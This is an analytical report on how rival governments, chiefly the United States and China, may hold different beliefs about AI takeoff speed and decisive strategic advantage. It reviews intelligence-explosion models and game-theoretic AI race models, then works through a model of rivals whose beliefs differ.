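# Asymmetric Beliefs About AI Takeoff Speed Between Rival Powers

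## Takeoff speed, decisive advantage and why rivals may disagree about them

Rival governments can agree that artificial intelligence matters and still disagree about what they are competing for. One government, the believer, expects AI systems to take over the research that produces better AI, which would speed up progress sharply. The balance of power could then shift within a few years towards whichever country got there first. Its rival, the doubter, expects AI to strengthen a country only as fast as its factories, offices and armies can put it to use, as happened with electricity and computing. The believer wants the largest data centres and tight security around them, while the doubter wants robots on the assembly line and cheap models that any firm can adapt.

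The United States and China are the main current example, though neither fits its role exactly. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, written by Richard Gray and Michael Gary for the Washington think tank CSIS around the start of 2026, describes American hopes for growth that rest on frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. It says Chinese policy favours narrower investments in manufacturing and consumer products, on the theory that these will pay off sooner. CNAS, another Washington think tank, reached a similar view in *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026). It judged that AGI was moving up Beijing's priorities but was not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it was in Silicon Valley.

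Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as people. Strategists took an early interest in it. *AGI*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, includes a 1997 definition from the field of international security that covered "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff is also called an intelligence explosion.

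### From automated research to a fast takeoff

The mathematician I. J. Good made the basic argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) follows recent usage in defining recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a process in which each AI system helps to build its successor. His definition includes cases where people still do almost all the work. In that sense RSI has begun, since AI companies already report that AI speeds up their research.

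Automating AI research may or may not lead to explosive progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on software, because a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas new chip factories take years. The paper argues that as AI systems approach the level of expert researchers, the company's effective research staff grows enormously. It estimates that one leading developer's present computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, where such companies now employ thousands. That staff would then find ways to make AI more capable or reduce the computing power it needs, so the same chips could support a larger or better staff, which would make further improvements.

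Against this, ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Ord sets out the standard way of modelling the contest. Let A be the efficiency of AI, C the computing power devoted to research and L the resulting AI labour, so that L = C × A. The rate of progress is then

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

where δ is the productivity of each researcher, λ (at most 1) allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Putting C × A in place of L gives

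dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With computing power held fixed, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before if λ is larger than β. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer and the explosion peters out.

Chan and colleagues express the same balance as a number, r, with the tipping point at 1. They cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates of r, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range after full automation and there were no other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

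That is a big assumption, because the estimates come from limited historical data and there are several possible obstacles. Training runs can take three months or more, and some research tasks may resist automation. Perhaps the most serious obstacle is that useful experiments may need ever more computing power as frontier models grow. Nobody yet knows whether they do, but if so, the available data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that AI has to become able to do a larger share of research tasks and also get more research out of each unit of computing power, and that the slower of the two sets the pace. Chan and colleagues think current productivity gains fall short of the threshold but are probably approaching it.

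Ord has a different reservation about the equation, in which A reaches infinity by a definite date when λ exceeds β. He shows that this can happen only if the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero, and he thinks such growth is somewhat less likely than recent models imply. But a tenfold increase in A would be enough for someone who believes in a fast takeoff, even if A never became infinite.

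### From a small lead to a decisive one

If two countries follow the same path six months apart, the laggard is now missing half a year of progress. If the pace rises tenfold, the same six-month gap equals five years of progress at today's pace. This is why Ord expects recursive self-improvement (RSI) to make a winner-take-all contest more likely, even when the rival is only a few months behind. But the laggard catches up once the leader's progress levels off, so the leader has to turn its advantage into power before then.

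The believer fears, or hopes for, a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), a lead so large that no rival, even a nuclear-armed one, could resist its holder. The term comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Sam Roggeveen's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, published by the Lowy Institute, quotes Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, on two ways a superintelligence might give its owner a DSA. It might cripple an adversary's command systems through cyberattack, or it might keep improving itself until that owner's scientific lead became insurmountable.

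*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions for a decisive advantage. Military capability would have to jump, because with gradual gains other states could keep up through their own projects or intervene before the leader finished. ASI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so that nuclear powers could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews suggested ways of defeating deterrence, such as finding every missile submarine and mobile launcher or building an impenetrable missile defence. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could work even against ASI, and others who expect espionage to remove the advantage before anyone could use it.

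There is much less evidence for this step than for the last. The estimates of r at least measure something that has happened, but nobody has comparable data on whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. A reasonable person could accept most of the case for a fast takeoff without being convinced that it would lead to a decisive advantage.

### The case for gradual diffusion

Many doubters reject the argument at an earlier step. They hold that AI's effects will arrive only as fast as firms, armies and governments adopt it, a view called gradual diffusion. Its best-known statement is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, turning them into products, and people deciding to use them. Each stage has its own limits on how fast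 it can move. Methods may improve quickly while the economic effects take decades, because workers have to retrain and firms have to reorganise.

The 2025 essay rejected fast takeoff outright. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published later that year, argues that many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI system, in laws, organisations and physical experiments, so a system could not remove them by improving its own design. This version of the claim depends less on the forecast that fast takeoff will not happen.

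Applied to great powers, the argument is a case against racing. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay in their newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan drew on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that national power depends more on adopting a general-purpose technology than on inventing it. A country that adopts an invention across its economy can do better than the country that invented it. They added that hundreds of thousands of people, mostly in private companies, know how to build AI, so the knowledge will not stay secret. They estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones and considered the gap unimportant. They thought America's real advantage was its cloud computing, digitisation and a workforce trained to use both.

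The current version accepts much more of the believer's case. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and say they take RSI seriously. They still claim that human and organisational change will set the pace. They also question the evidence for RSI, most of which comes from tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Chan and colleagues cite a contrary case, in which an automated system's paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. A workshop is a fairly low bar, though, and the rejections are evidence only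 about the agents of mid-2026.

This position is harder to refute than the one of 2025, since rapid progress inside the laboratories no longer counts against it. It looks weakest on military power. Hospitals and factories may take decades to adopt AI, but a state that wants to break into its rival's command networks needs only one competent agency with permission to try. Chan and colleagues name cyberspace as a domain where a modest lead might become decisive. But CNAS points out that a state with AGI would still have to apply it to particular tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, which could sometimes prove unworkable. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much power a government could draw from AI before the rest of society had adopted it.

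### Four beliefs that need not go together

People who discuss an AI race tend to combine beliefs about four things: how fast AI will improve, whether being first is decisive, who is ahead, and what the rival believes. A government can hold any one of these beliefs without holding the others.

Wang expects a great deal from AI but doubts that it will produce a DSA. In December 2025, he called himself a sceptic "only of the decisive strategic advantage". He thought that if American laboratories reached superintelligence, Chinese ones would probably follow closely. A government that shared his view could expect AGI soon and still put its money into power stations and factories.

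A government might also believe the reverse, that AI will improve slowly but the leader will still win by compounding small gains year after year. Katzke and Futerman think this path is possible but less likely than a sudden jump, because the losing side would see defeat coming in time to interfere and because gradual gains tend to spread across borders.

A government's view of who is ahead depends on what it counts. Wang put American models ahead, though not by years. China led in factory robots in 2024, with about two million to America's fewer than 400,000, according to CSIS. Measures of adoption differ on which country leads. A July 2024 survey found that 83 per cent of Chinese organisations were using generative AI, against 65 per cent of American ones, while Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 15 per cent of working-age people in China were using AI, against 26 per cent in the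 United States. Each government could conclude from these figures that it was winning, without having any view about takeoff.

Second-order beliefs, meaning what one side thinks the other believes, can matter even to a government that thinks a decisive strategic advantage is a fantasy, because a rival that believes in it may act on that belief. Governments can also misread each other. Rendall and colleagues observed in 2026 that a story of two superpowers racing had taken hold in the United States, while China's public statements and behavior did not clearly suggest that it meant to reach artificial superintelligence first. They add that China might feel compelled to race if the story spreads.

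### Two dilemmas

People who say "if we don't build it, they will" usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. In that game, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced than that both did. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND, takes its title from this game. Katzke and Futerman think the race to artificial superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same, and races only if it expects the other to race.

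In their illustrative numbers, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore does best by matching its rival, since racing against a racer yields 1 rather than 0, and holding back when the rival does yields 10 rather than 2. If a side is unsure what its rival will do, holding back has the higher expected payoff when it thinks the chance that the rival will hold back is above one in nine.

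If the lone racer's prize rises from 2 to 12 and the other payoffs stay the same, racing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The choice between the two models therefore depends on how much winning alone would be worth. Katzke and Futerman rate the prize low because they think a race could bring war, loss of control over the ASI, or a dangerous concentration of power inside the winning state. Someone who worries less about these dangers, and expects a DSA, will rate it higher.

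A doubter may not recognise either game. If it expects a lone racer to gain little, it has little reason to race or to fear a rival that does. The believer may meanwhile be preparing for a race that the doubter has not joined. The believer might then race alone, and the doubter might ignore the project or attack it in case the believer is right. If the believer announces what it expects, that could reassure the doubter, frighten it, or persuade it to race too.

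## Formal models of an AI race and their assumption that rivals agree

Researchers have built formal models of AI races since at least 2013. In these models, rivals can differ in capability and sometimes in how much they know about each other, but they nearly always share the same view of what advanced AI would do and what it would be worth. Usually both believe it would be powerful and valuable, and occasionally both doubt it.

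Formal models of an AI race mostly leave out disagreement between governments about whether a fast takeoff is coming. Such disagreement is harder to model than ignorance. Game theory has standard tools for modeling a government that does not know how good its rival's AI is, something a well-placed spy could find out. But two governments could share every fact they have and still disagree about takeoff, and more spying would not settle that.

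### What rivals know about each other's strength

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a model that many later ones draw on. Several teams race to build the first AI. Each chooses its level of safety on a continuous scale, and more safety slows it down. If the winner skimped on safety, a disaster may follow that harms every team. How much a team minds losing depends on its enmity towards the others.

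In the model in *Racing to the precipice*, more teams and more enmity make disaster more likely, especially if taking risks counts for more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about each other. For example, if two teams know they are level, each knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race, whereas a team that has no idea where it stands cannot tell whether the same cut would gain it anything.

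*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) also studies rivals of unequal capability who have incomplete information about each other and must decide how much to invest in safety. A RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon lists it among studies of how changing what rivals know can promote cooperation.

In both models the uncertainty is about capability. Every team in the Armstrong model assumes that the first AI will be powerful enough to transform the world, which is why each is willing to cut corners to finish first. A team that doubted this would have much less reason to do so.

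### The prize and the date of AGI

Abraham and colleagues published a simpler game in December 2025. Two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI and receive a payoff of A. The other can still adopt the technology afterwards and receives B. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to develop AGI first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first is x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction or war between great powers.

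A country's expected payoffs are then:

| Its own choice | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerate | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline. By accelerating, a country improves its expected share of the prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B) and takes on the cost c. It therefore accelerates if

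(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.25, for example, the gain is 1.5. Two countries that put the danger at 1 will both race. If they put it at 2, they face a trust dilemma instead.

Once one country accelerates, both will suffer c whatever its rival does, so the danger no longer deters the rival, which always does better by accelerating too. This assumes that a second racer adds no further risk. Abraham and colleagues suggest relaxing that assumption in later work. It matters a good deal, because a country that thought its own acceleration would add to the danger might hold back even after its rival had started to race.

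They also consider a repeated version, in which AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability p and the countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Let C be a country's return per round when both keep to the baseline, and F its return when it alone accelerates. If each country fixes its pace at the start, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

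The first factor depends on timelines. If the countries expect AGI to take two rounds on average, p is 0.5 and the factor is 1. If they expect it to take ten, p is 0.9 and the factor falls to one-ninth. When AGI is distant, the prospect of winning it matters less, and the decision depends on whether steady development brings higher returns than haste in the meantime. Each country may also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever accelerates. If AGI is far enough away, this threat can sustain restraint, provided that joint restraint brings higher returns per round than a joint race and that each country can detect when the other breaks it.

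Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, had reached a similar conclusion about timelines with a different method. They simulated a population of developers who imitate successful strategies. Developers who ignore safety work faster but may suffer a disaster that wipes out their gains. If ignoring safety makes a developer one and a half times as fast and the final prize is near, safe strategies win out only when the chance of disaster is above 78 per cent, even though developers as a group would do better with safety once the chance passes 33 per cent. When the prize is remote, the returns from each step of development matter more and safe strategies generally take over.

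If timelines matter this much, rivals with different timelines may well behave differently. Han and colleagues mention that experts' expectations vary between regions, but they use this variation to compare different races. All players in any single race face the same number of steps.

Abraham and colleagues explicitly assume that both countries have the same information and therefore perceive the benefits and risks in the same way. They also assume symmetrical payoffs. Their advice to policymakers accordingly covers only situations in which the United States and China agree on whether the benefits of being first outweigh the risks. If both judge that the benefits are greater, they are stuck in a race, and if both judge that the risks are greater, they have reason to cooperate.

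Under "differing perceptions", they list this gap among the extensions they would like to see, noting that countries may interpret the same information differently, which would change their expected payoffs and so their choices. They treat incomplete information separately, and also suggest letting one country gain more than the other from being first. Another extension on their list comes close to the disagreement between believer and doubter. The payoffs A and B combine the rewards of developing AGI and of spreading it through the economy, although there is evidence that the United States may care more about developing it and China about spreading it. Two countries that differed in this way would disagree about A − B, on which the whole result depends.

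The same assumption appears in work on whether rivals would keep agreements. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) of a series on AI chips that can prove how their owners have used them examines when two powers would keep a treaty restricting AI development. Keeping the treaty is worth 1 to each. If winning a race is worth 1.5, and a race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, a power gains by cheating only if it would then have at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, about 56 per cent is enough. Aarne and Petrie give both powers the same values, so both are equally tempted to cheat. A government that expected a decisive advantage would presumably value winning more than one that did not, and might be the only one tempted to cheat.

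### How bad losing control would be

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) asked when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. Their model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, separated by a capability gap Δ. Each state either races or pauses, and pausing is assumed to be completely safe. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Unlike in some other models, neither state can sabotage the other.

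A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. When W is 1, the winner takes everything. Both states lose C if ASI is uncontrolled. This C is unrelated to the interim returns in the RAND model. C can be greater than 1, so a state may regard catastrophe as much worse than defeat, which Armstrong and colleagues had not allowed for.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

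P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Roussel and colleagues call the parameter σ "technological uncertainty." When σ is close to zero, the slightest lead guarantees victory, and when it is large, each side has a nearly even chance of winning. Racing while a rival pauses improves a state's odds, more so when σ is small.

Depending on these quantities, the two states are in one of four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both fear catastrophe enough to pause. In Preemption, both race because they fear the rival's victory more than catastrophe. In Trust, they face a trust dilemma. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway and does not want to risk disaster, while the laggard races because cutting corners gives it its best chance of catching up.

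For two states of equal capability, their formulas give the following thresholds for C:

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

The states are in Preemption below the first threshold, in Trust between the two, and in Safe Harmony above the second. Subversion requires a gap in capability. If W = 1 and σ = 0.1 again, and the frontrunner's lead gives it an 88 per cent chance of winning when both sides make the same choice, then at C = 2 the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

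The table also shows why Roussel and colleagues conclude that certainty encourages racing. When σ doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, a catastrophe need be only half as bad to make joint restraint stable. States have less reason to risk catastrophe because racing is less likely to bring victory. Between equally capable states, a racer beats a pausing rival about 82 per cent of the time when σ is 0.1, but only 68 per cent when it is 0.2.

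Roussel and colleagues describe this as certainty that ASI is possible, but the equations don't seem to support that reading. One of the two states always wins in the model, whatever the value of σ, so no value can represent a belief that ASI is impossible. A large σ represents doubt about who will win. The result is better read as a claim that states race harder when they think their efforts will settle the outcome. That is plausible, but we can infer little from it about a state that thinks the prize is small or decades away.

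The two states also share the same W, C and σ. Roussel and colleagues treat C as an objective fact in the model, but point out that states act on the cost they perceive. They believe this perceived cost is rising, citing open letters from researchers, polls of Americans, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that several governments later set up. This evidence suggests that concern has spread, but it does not provide separate estimates of C for Washington and Beijing. A moratorium that made sense at the average of their estimates might make sense to only one of them.

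They propose future work on a model in which each player has its own belief about how harmful uncontrolled ASI would be. They expect that differences in these beliefs, and how much each side can learn about the other's, would affect whether a moratorium is rational. They also propose making each state unsure how far ahead or behind it is, and conjecture, in line with Armstrong and colleagues, that this would make a moratorium stable in more cases. They do not propose giving each state its own belief about W, although a state that believes in a decisive strategic advantage would put W close to 1 and one that doubts it might put W far lower.

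### Whether the rival knows what superintelligence means

Katzke and Futerman treated agreement between the rivals as a premise. They wanted to criticise the case for an American race on its own terms, so they granted its advocates' assumptions that ASI gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. They also assumed that states care above all about survival. Under these assumptions, a state would see a rival's ASI project as a threat to its existence and might go to war to stop it.

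They name three exceptions in which a country could develop ASI without a serious risk of war between great powers. Its nuclear-armed rivals might not have "woken up" to what ASI could do. It might hide its progress, though they doubt that anyone could conceal the data centres, energy use and supply chains involved. Or its rivals might think they had a good enough chance of winning themselves, which would require a race so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

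The unaware rival is an extreme kind of doubter. Katzke and Futerman quickly dismiss this exception, arguing that America has no reason to race if its rivals are unaware, since the case for racing depends on the rivals racing too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make the same point about China in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that if China is not planning to build AGI rapidly, no one else urgently needs to do so.

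This is a good reply to a government whose only motive is fear of coming second. It works less well against a government that wants military dominance for its own sake, a motive that Katzke and Futerman exclude by assuming that states seek security. It also doesn't address a believer that expects its rival to reach the same belief in a few years and hopes to finish before then. That believer could accept that nobody else is racing today and see that as a reason to hurry.

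The reply also assumes that the believer can tell whether its rival is racing. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of an ASI it built, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it regards loss of control and Chinese dominance as equally bad, it builds the ASI. If it put the Chinese chance at 5 per cent, it would hold back. A mistake about China could therefore determine what the United States does, even if its estimate of the danger from ASI is correct.

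Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, but this holds only for states that agree about the stakes. They do not propose a version of their game in which only one state understands the implications of ASI. They didn't need one, since the argument they were testing assumes that both states do.

### Doubts about whether a rival will ever stop

More recent models add time and uncertainty but still assume that the rivals agree about the stakes. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two sovereign agents weigh a first-mover prize against the chance that deploying AGI too early will cause a catastrophe. The value of the prize fluctuates randomly but is the same for both agents.

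Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, modeled two competing firms and suggested that their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can change its speed at any moment, and can pause and restart. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at its own steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge. A firm's profits rise as its own AI improves and fall as its rival's AI improves.

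Whether the firms race depends on a measure of the danger. In one numerical case, safety advances at half the maximum speed of development. When the measure is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. Above 1, developing only as fast as safety advances is an equilibrium, and racing regardless of circumstances is not. Between 0.5 and 1, both are equilibria. So two rivals who agree about everything can still end up in a race that both would prefer to avoid, because each expects the other to race.

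Fudenberg and Koh then hide each firm's latest work from its rival until deployment. A longer delay before deployment makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that abandons it can build a bigger lead before the other responds. The firms don't know each other's current capabilities, but they still agree about the danger and the value of a lead, so the paper does not cover the kind of disagreement this report examines.

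An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026), comes closer. In its model, each firm keeps improving its technology until it stops for good, and the risk of disaster lasts until both have stopped. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, both know that they are rational, and the danger eventually outweighs the gains, they stop in time, because a firm that stops knows that its rival will notice and follow. But if each suspects that the other may be a "crazy type" that will never stop, the outcome depends on trust, meaning the probability that each assigns to the other being rational.

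With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With somewhat more trust, the firms may either stop together or race forever. With still more trust, a firm becomes willing to stop first, and the chance that two rational firms race forever falls quickly as trust rises. In one numerical example, the boundaries between these cases are roughly a 9 per cent and a 17 per cent chance that the rival is rational. These boundaries are low because racing in that example brings disaster quickly, which makes stopping worthwhile even if the rival probably will not follow.

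Information can also do harm here, but for a different reason than in the Armstrong model. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for that news before stopping itself, and if both firms wait, neither stops. At moderate levels of trust, faster news can therefore break an arrangement to stop together. News has to arrive much faster still before a firm will risk stopping first.

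To a doubter, a believer might look much like the crazy type. A government convinced that victory would bring a decisive strategic advantage might refuse to stop at any level of danger its rival could recognise. *Racing to Ruin* is therefore the closest of these models to one with second-order beliefs. It still matches this situation only loosely, because both firms in the model know exactly how dangerous the technology is and start out equally suspicious of each other. The crazy type also never stops, whatever it learns, whereas a believer might change its mind if progress slowed or it came to think its rival was not racing.

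## A worked model of rivals with different beliefs

The example below uses simple arithmetic to fill part of the gap that the formal models leave. It gives each government its own belief about what AI will bring. The numbers are illustrative, not measured, so the important results are where the thresholds fall and what changes them.

### Racing

Suppose that two governments have an even chance of being first to advanced AI if both race or if neither does. A government that races alone has a 0.8 chance, which leaves its rival with 0.2. Racing lowers a government's payoff by 10. Let V be the value that a government places on being first.

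Racing raises a government's chance by 0.3 whatever its rival does: from 0.5 to 0.8 if the rival holds back, and from 0.2 to 0.5 if it doesn't. So racing pays when

0.3V > 10

which means when V is above about 33. A believer who expects a decisive strategic advantage might put V at 100, and a doubter might put it at 5. The net payoffs, as each government reckons them, are:

| | Believer (V = 100) | Doubter (V = 5) | Former doubter (V = 40) |
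|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 50 | 2.5 | 20 |
| Only the believer races | 70 | 1 | 8 |
| Both race | 40 | −7.5 | 10 |

The believer races alone and nets 70. The doubter stays out because it expects to lose only 1.5 from the believer's project. The two cannot agree on a treaty to stop the project at this point, because the believer would want at least 20 in compensation and the doubter would see no reason to offer more than 1.5.

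Now suppose the believer talks about what it expects, and this raises the doubter's V to 40. The former doubter joins the race, because it gets 10 by racing and only 8 by staying out. The believer's net falls to 40, below the 50 it would have had if neither had raced. The believer's talk has put both governments in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would prefer a treaty, but either would gain by cheating on it, the believer by 20 and the former doubter by 2.

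A believer that foresaw this would keep quiet if it could, but it may need to make its case in public to get the money. If staying quiet means that neither power races, the believer nets 50. If it speaks, and there is a chance t that its rival hears and changes its mind, it nets 70 − 30t on average. Speaking is better as long as t is below two-thirds, so a believer could reasonably accept a better than even chance of starting a race it would rather avoid.

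The doubter doesn't have to be fully convinced to join the race either. If it thinks the believer is right with probability q, its V is 100q + 5(1 − q), which passes 33 when q is about 0.3. Once the believer is racing, a doubter that stays out loses 20 if the believer is right, whereas a doubter that joins wastes only 8.5 if the believer is wrong. A government can therefore race for a decisive advantage even when it thinks that advantage is unlikely.

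### Whether rational rivals can keep disagreeing

Spending 10 on a race makes sense only for a government whose V is above 33, so the doubter can infer from the spending what its rival believes. Should the doubter also change its own mind about AI?

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) proved that two people with the same prior probabilities cannot hold different estimates of an event if those estimates are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Each should treat the other's estimate as a clue to evidence they have not seen, and keep revising their own until the two match. Rational governments with the same priors therefore could not hold different estimates of takeoff speed if those estimates were common knowledge.

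Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives three reasons why states might nevertheless expect different results from a war. Emotion may bias their leaders, the world may be so complex that analysts draw different conclusions from the same facts, or one state may have private information. He counts only private information as consistent with strict rationality. Disagreement about takeoff probably involves all three, but much of it seems to come from complexity, since sharing facts would not settle it.

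Fearon was responding to the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who held that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength", an idea known as mutual optimism. Suppose two states dispute $100 and a war would cost each $20. If both feel certain of winning, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division of $100 can give both that much.

The believer and the doubter disagree about the size of the prize rather than about who would win it, which should make some bargains easier. A doubter would accept very little in return for a promise never to race, because it doesn't want to race anyway. If the promise held, it could leave the believer 30 better off, the difference between racing alone and racing against a rival. But nothing would hold the doubter to the promise if it changed its mind.

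Mutual optimism has its own problem, which *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) illustrates with dice. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. They can then bet on who has the higher number, but each must pay a small fee to play, and either can refuse. If Alice considered only her own roll, she would play with a 4 or more. But Bob will reason the same way, so if he agrees to play he must have at least a 4, and Alice's 4 can at best tie. She should therefore play only with a 5 or a 6. Bob can work this out too, which rules out the 5s, and two players with 6s would pay the fee only to tie, so neither plays.

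A general whose enemy is willing to fight should wonder what the enemy knows. Fey and Ramsay proved that mutual optimism cannot cause war if war requires both sides to choose it and they share the same priors. The result holds even if leaders sometimes ignore bad news.

The theorem does not apply directly to an AI race, however, because neither building a data centre nor sabotaging one requires a rival's consent. Fey and Ramsay examined such one-sided decisions in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011) and concluded that mutual optimism is then neither necessary nor sufficient for war. Slantchev and Tarar defended Blainey in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*. They argued that optimism can lead to war through two familiar mechanisms: a state may accept some risk of war in return for better terms, and it may have to take costly steps to prove its strength.

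Another option is to drop the assumption of shared priors. In a 2004 model by Alastair Smith and Allan Stam, two nations start with different estimates of who would win a war. Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, objected that this comes close to saying that nations fight because they like to. They also asked what different priors could represent other than differences in education, culture or experience, which they would count as information. Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*, replied that their approach was useful for studying how rational actors who disagree might settle their differences.

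Smith and Stam's approach seems more natural for takeoff. Generals can study hundreds of past wars, but nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so a government's estimate will depend more on its starting assumptions. New evidence may not settle the matter. In an example from Fey and Ramsay's comment, two rational observers both put the chance of victory at a third. Both then learn that a certain possibility is false. One had already ruled it out and stays at a third, while the other moves to a half. A striking AI result could make two governments' estimates diverge in the same way.

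Fearon also notes that if leaders reasoned as the theory requires, diplomatic records should show them concluding from an enemy's refusal to back down that the enemy was stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear instance, though he found that leaders very commonly revised their view of an enemy's willingness to fight. If governments treat AI spending in the same way, a doubter that sees its rival spend heavily on a race will decide that the rival is committed to it long before accepting that the rival's beliefs about AI are correct.

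### Misreading a rival

Two governments can also end up in a race that neither wants. In a trust dilemma, for example, each government might get 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 1 if it holds back while its rival races. If a government believes its rival will race with probability p, racing brings it 3 − p on average and holding back brings 4 − 3p, so racing is better when p is above one half.

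Suppose that a government sets p at 0.6 because it thinks its rival is a believer, when the rival is actually a doubter with no plans to race. That mistake is enough to make the government race. The outcome then depends on how much the rival minds being left behind. If the rival has the same payoffs as the first government, it sees the project and joins in, and both end up with 2. The first government will then feel that it was right about its rival. If the rival is an indifferent doubter with V = 5, it does nothing, and the first government gets a payoff of 3 when it could have had 4. It might never discover its mistake, because it could assume that the rival was racing in secret.

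How much suspicion restraint can survive depends on the payoffs. A government holds back as long as

p < (a − b) / [(a − b) + (c − d)]

where a, b, c and d are its payoffs from joint restraint, racing alone, racing together and being left behind. If fear of an accident made joint restraint worth 6 instead of 4, the limit would rise from one half to three-quarters. With the payoffs that Katzke and Futerman chose, it is eight-ninths, and they conclude that inspections under a treaty on superintelligence could be far from perfect and still do their job. But as b approaches a, the limit falls towards zero.

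Fearon doubts that two states would ever be stuck in such a game, which he calls a stag hunt. He argues that if coordination were their only problem, they could solve it by talking. But talking works only if each side believes what the other says. In this example, even a government that intends to race gets 3 instead of 2 if its rival holds back, so it would make the same peaceful promises as a government that meant them.

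Game theorists call such statements cheap talk, because the speaker loses nothing by making them. Fearon shows why cheap talk usually fails between adversaries. If one side adjusted its behaviour to what the other said, the other would say whatever brought the best response, true or not, so the listener would learn nothing. He allows for exceptions, such as when two states deal with each other so often that a reputation for honesty is worth protecting.

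His example is July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. This was true, but Russia would have had reason to say it even if it were false, and the Germans discounted it. Germany's foreign secretary had written days earlier that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

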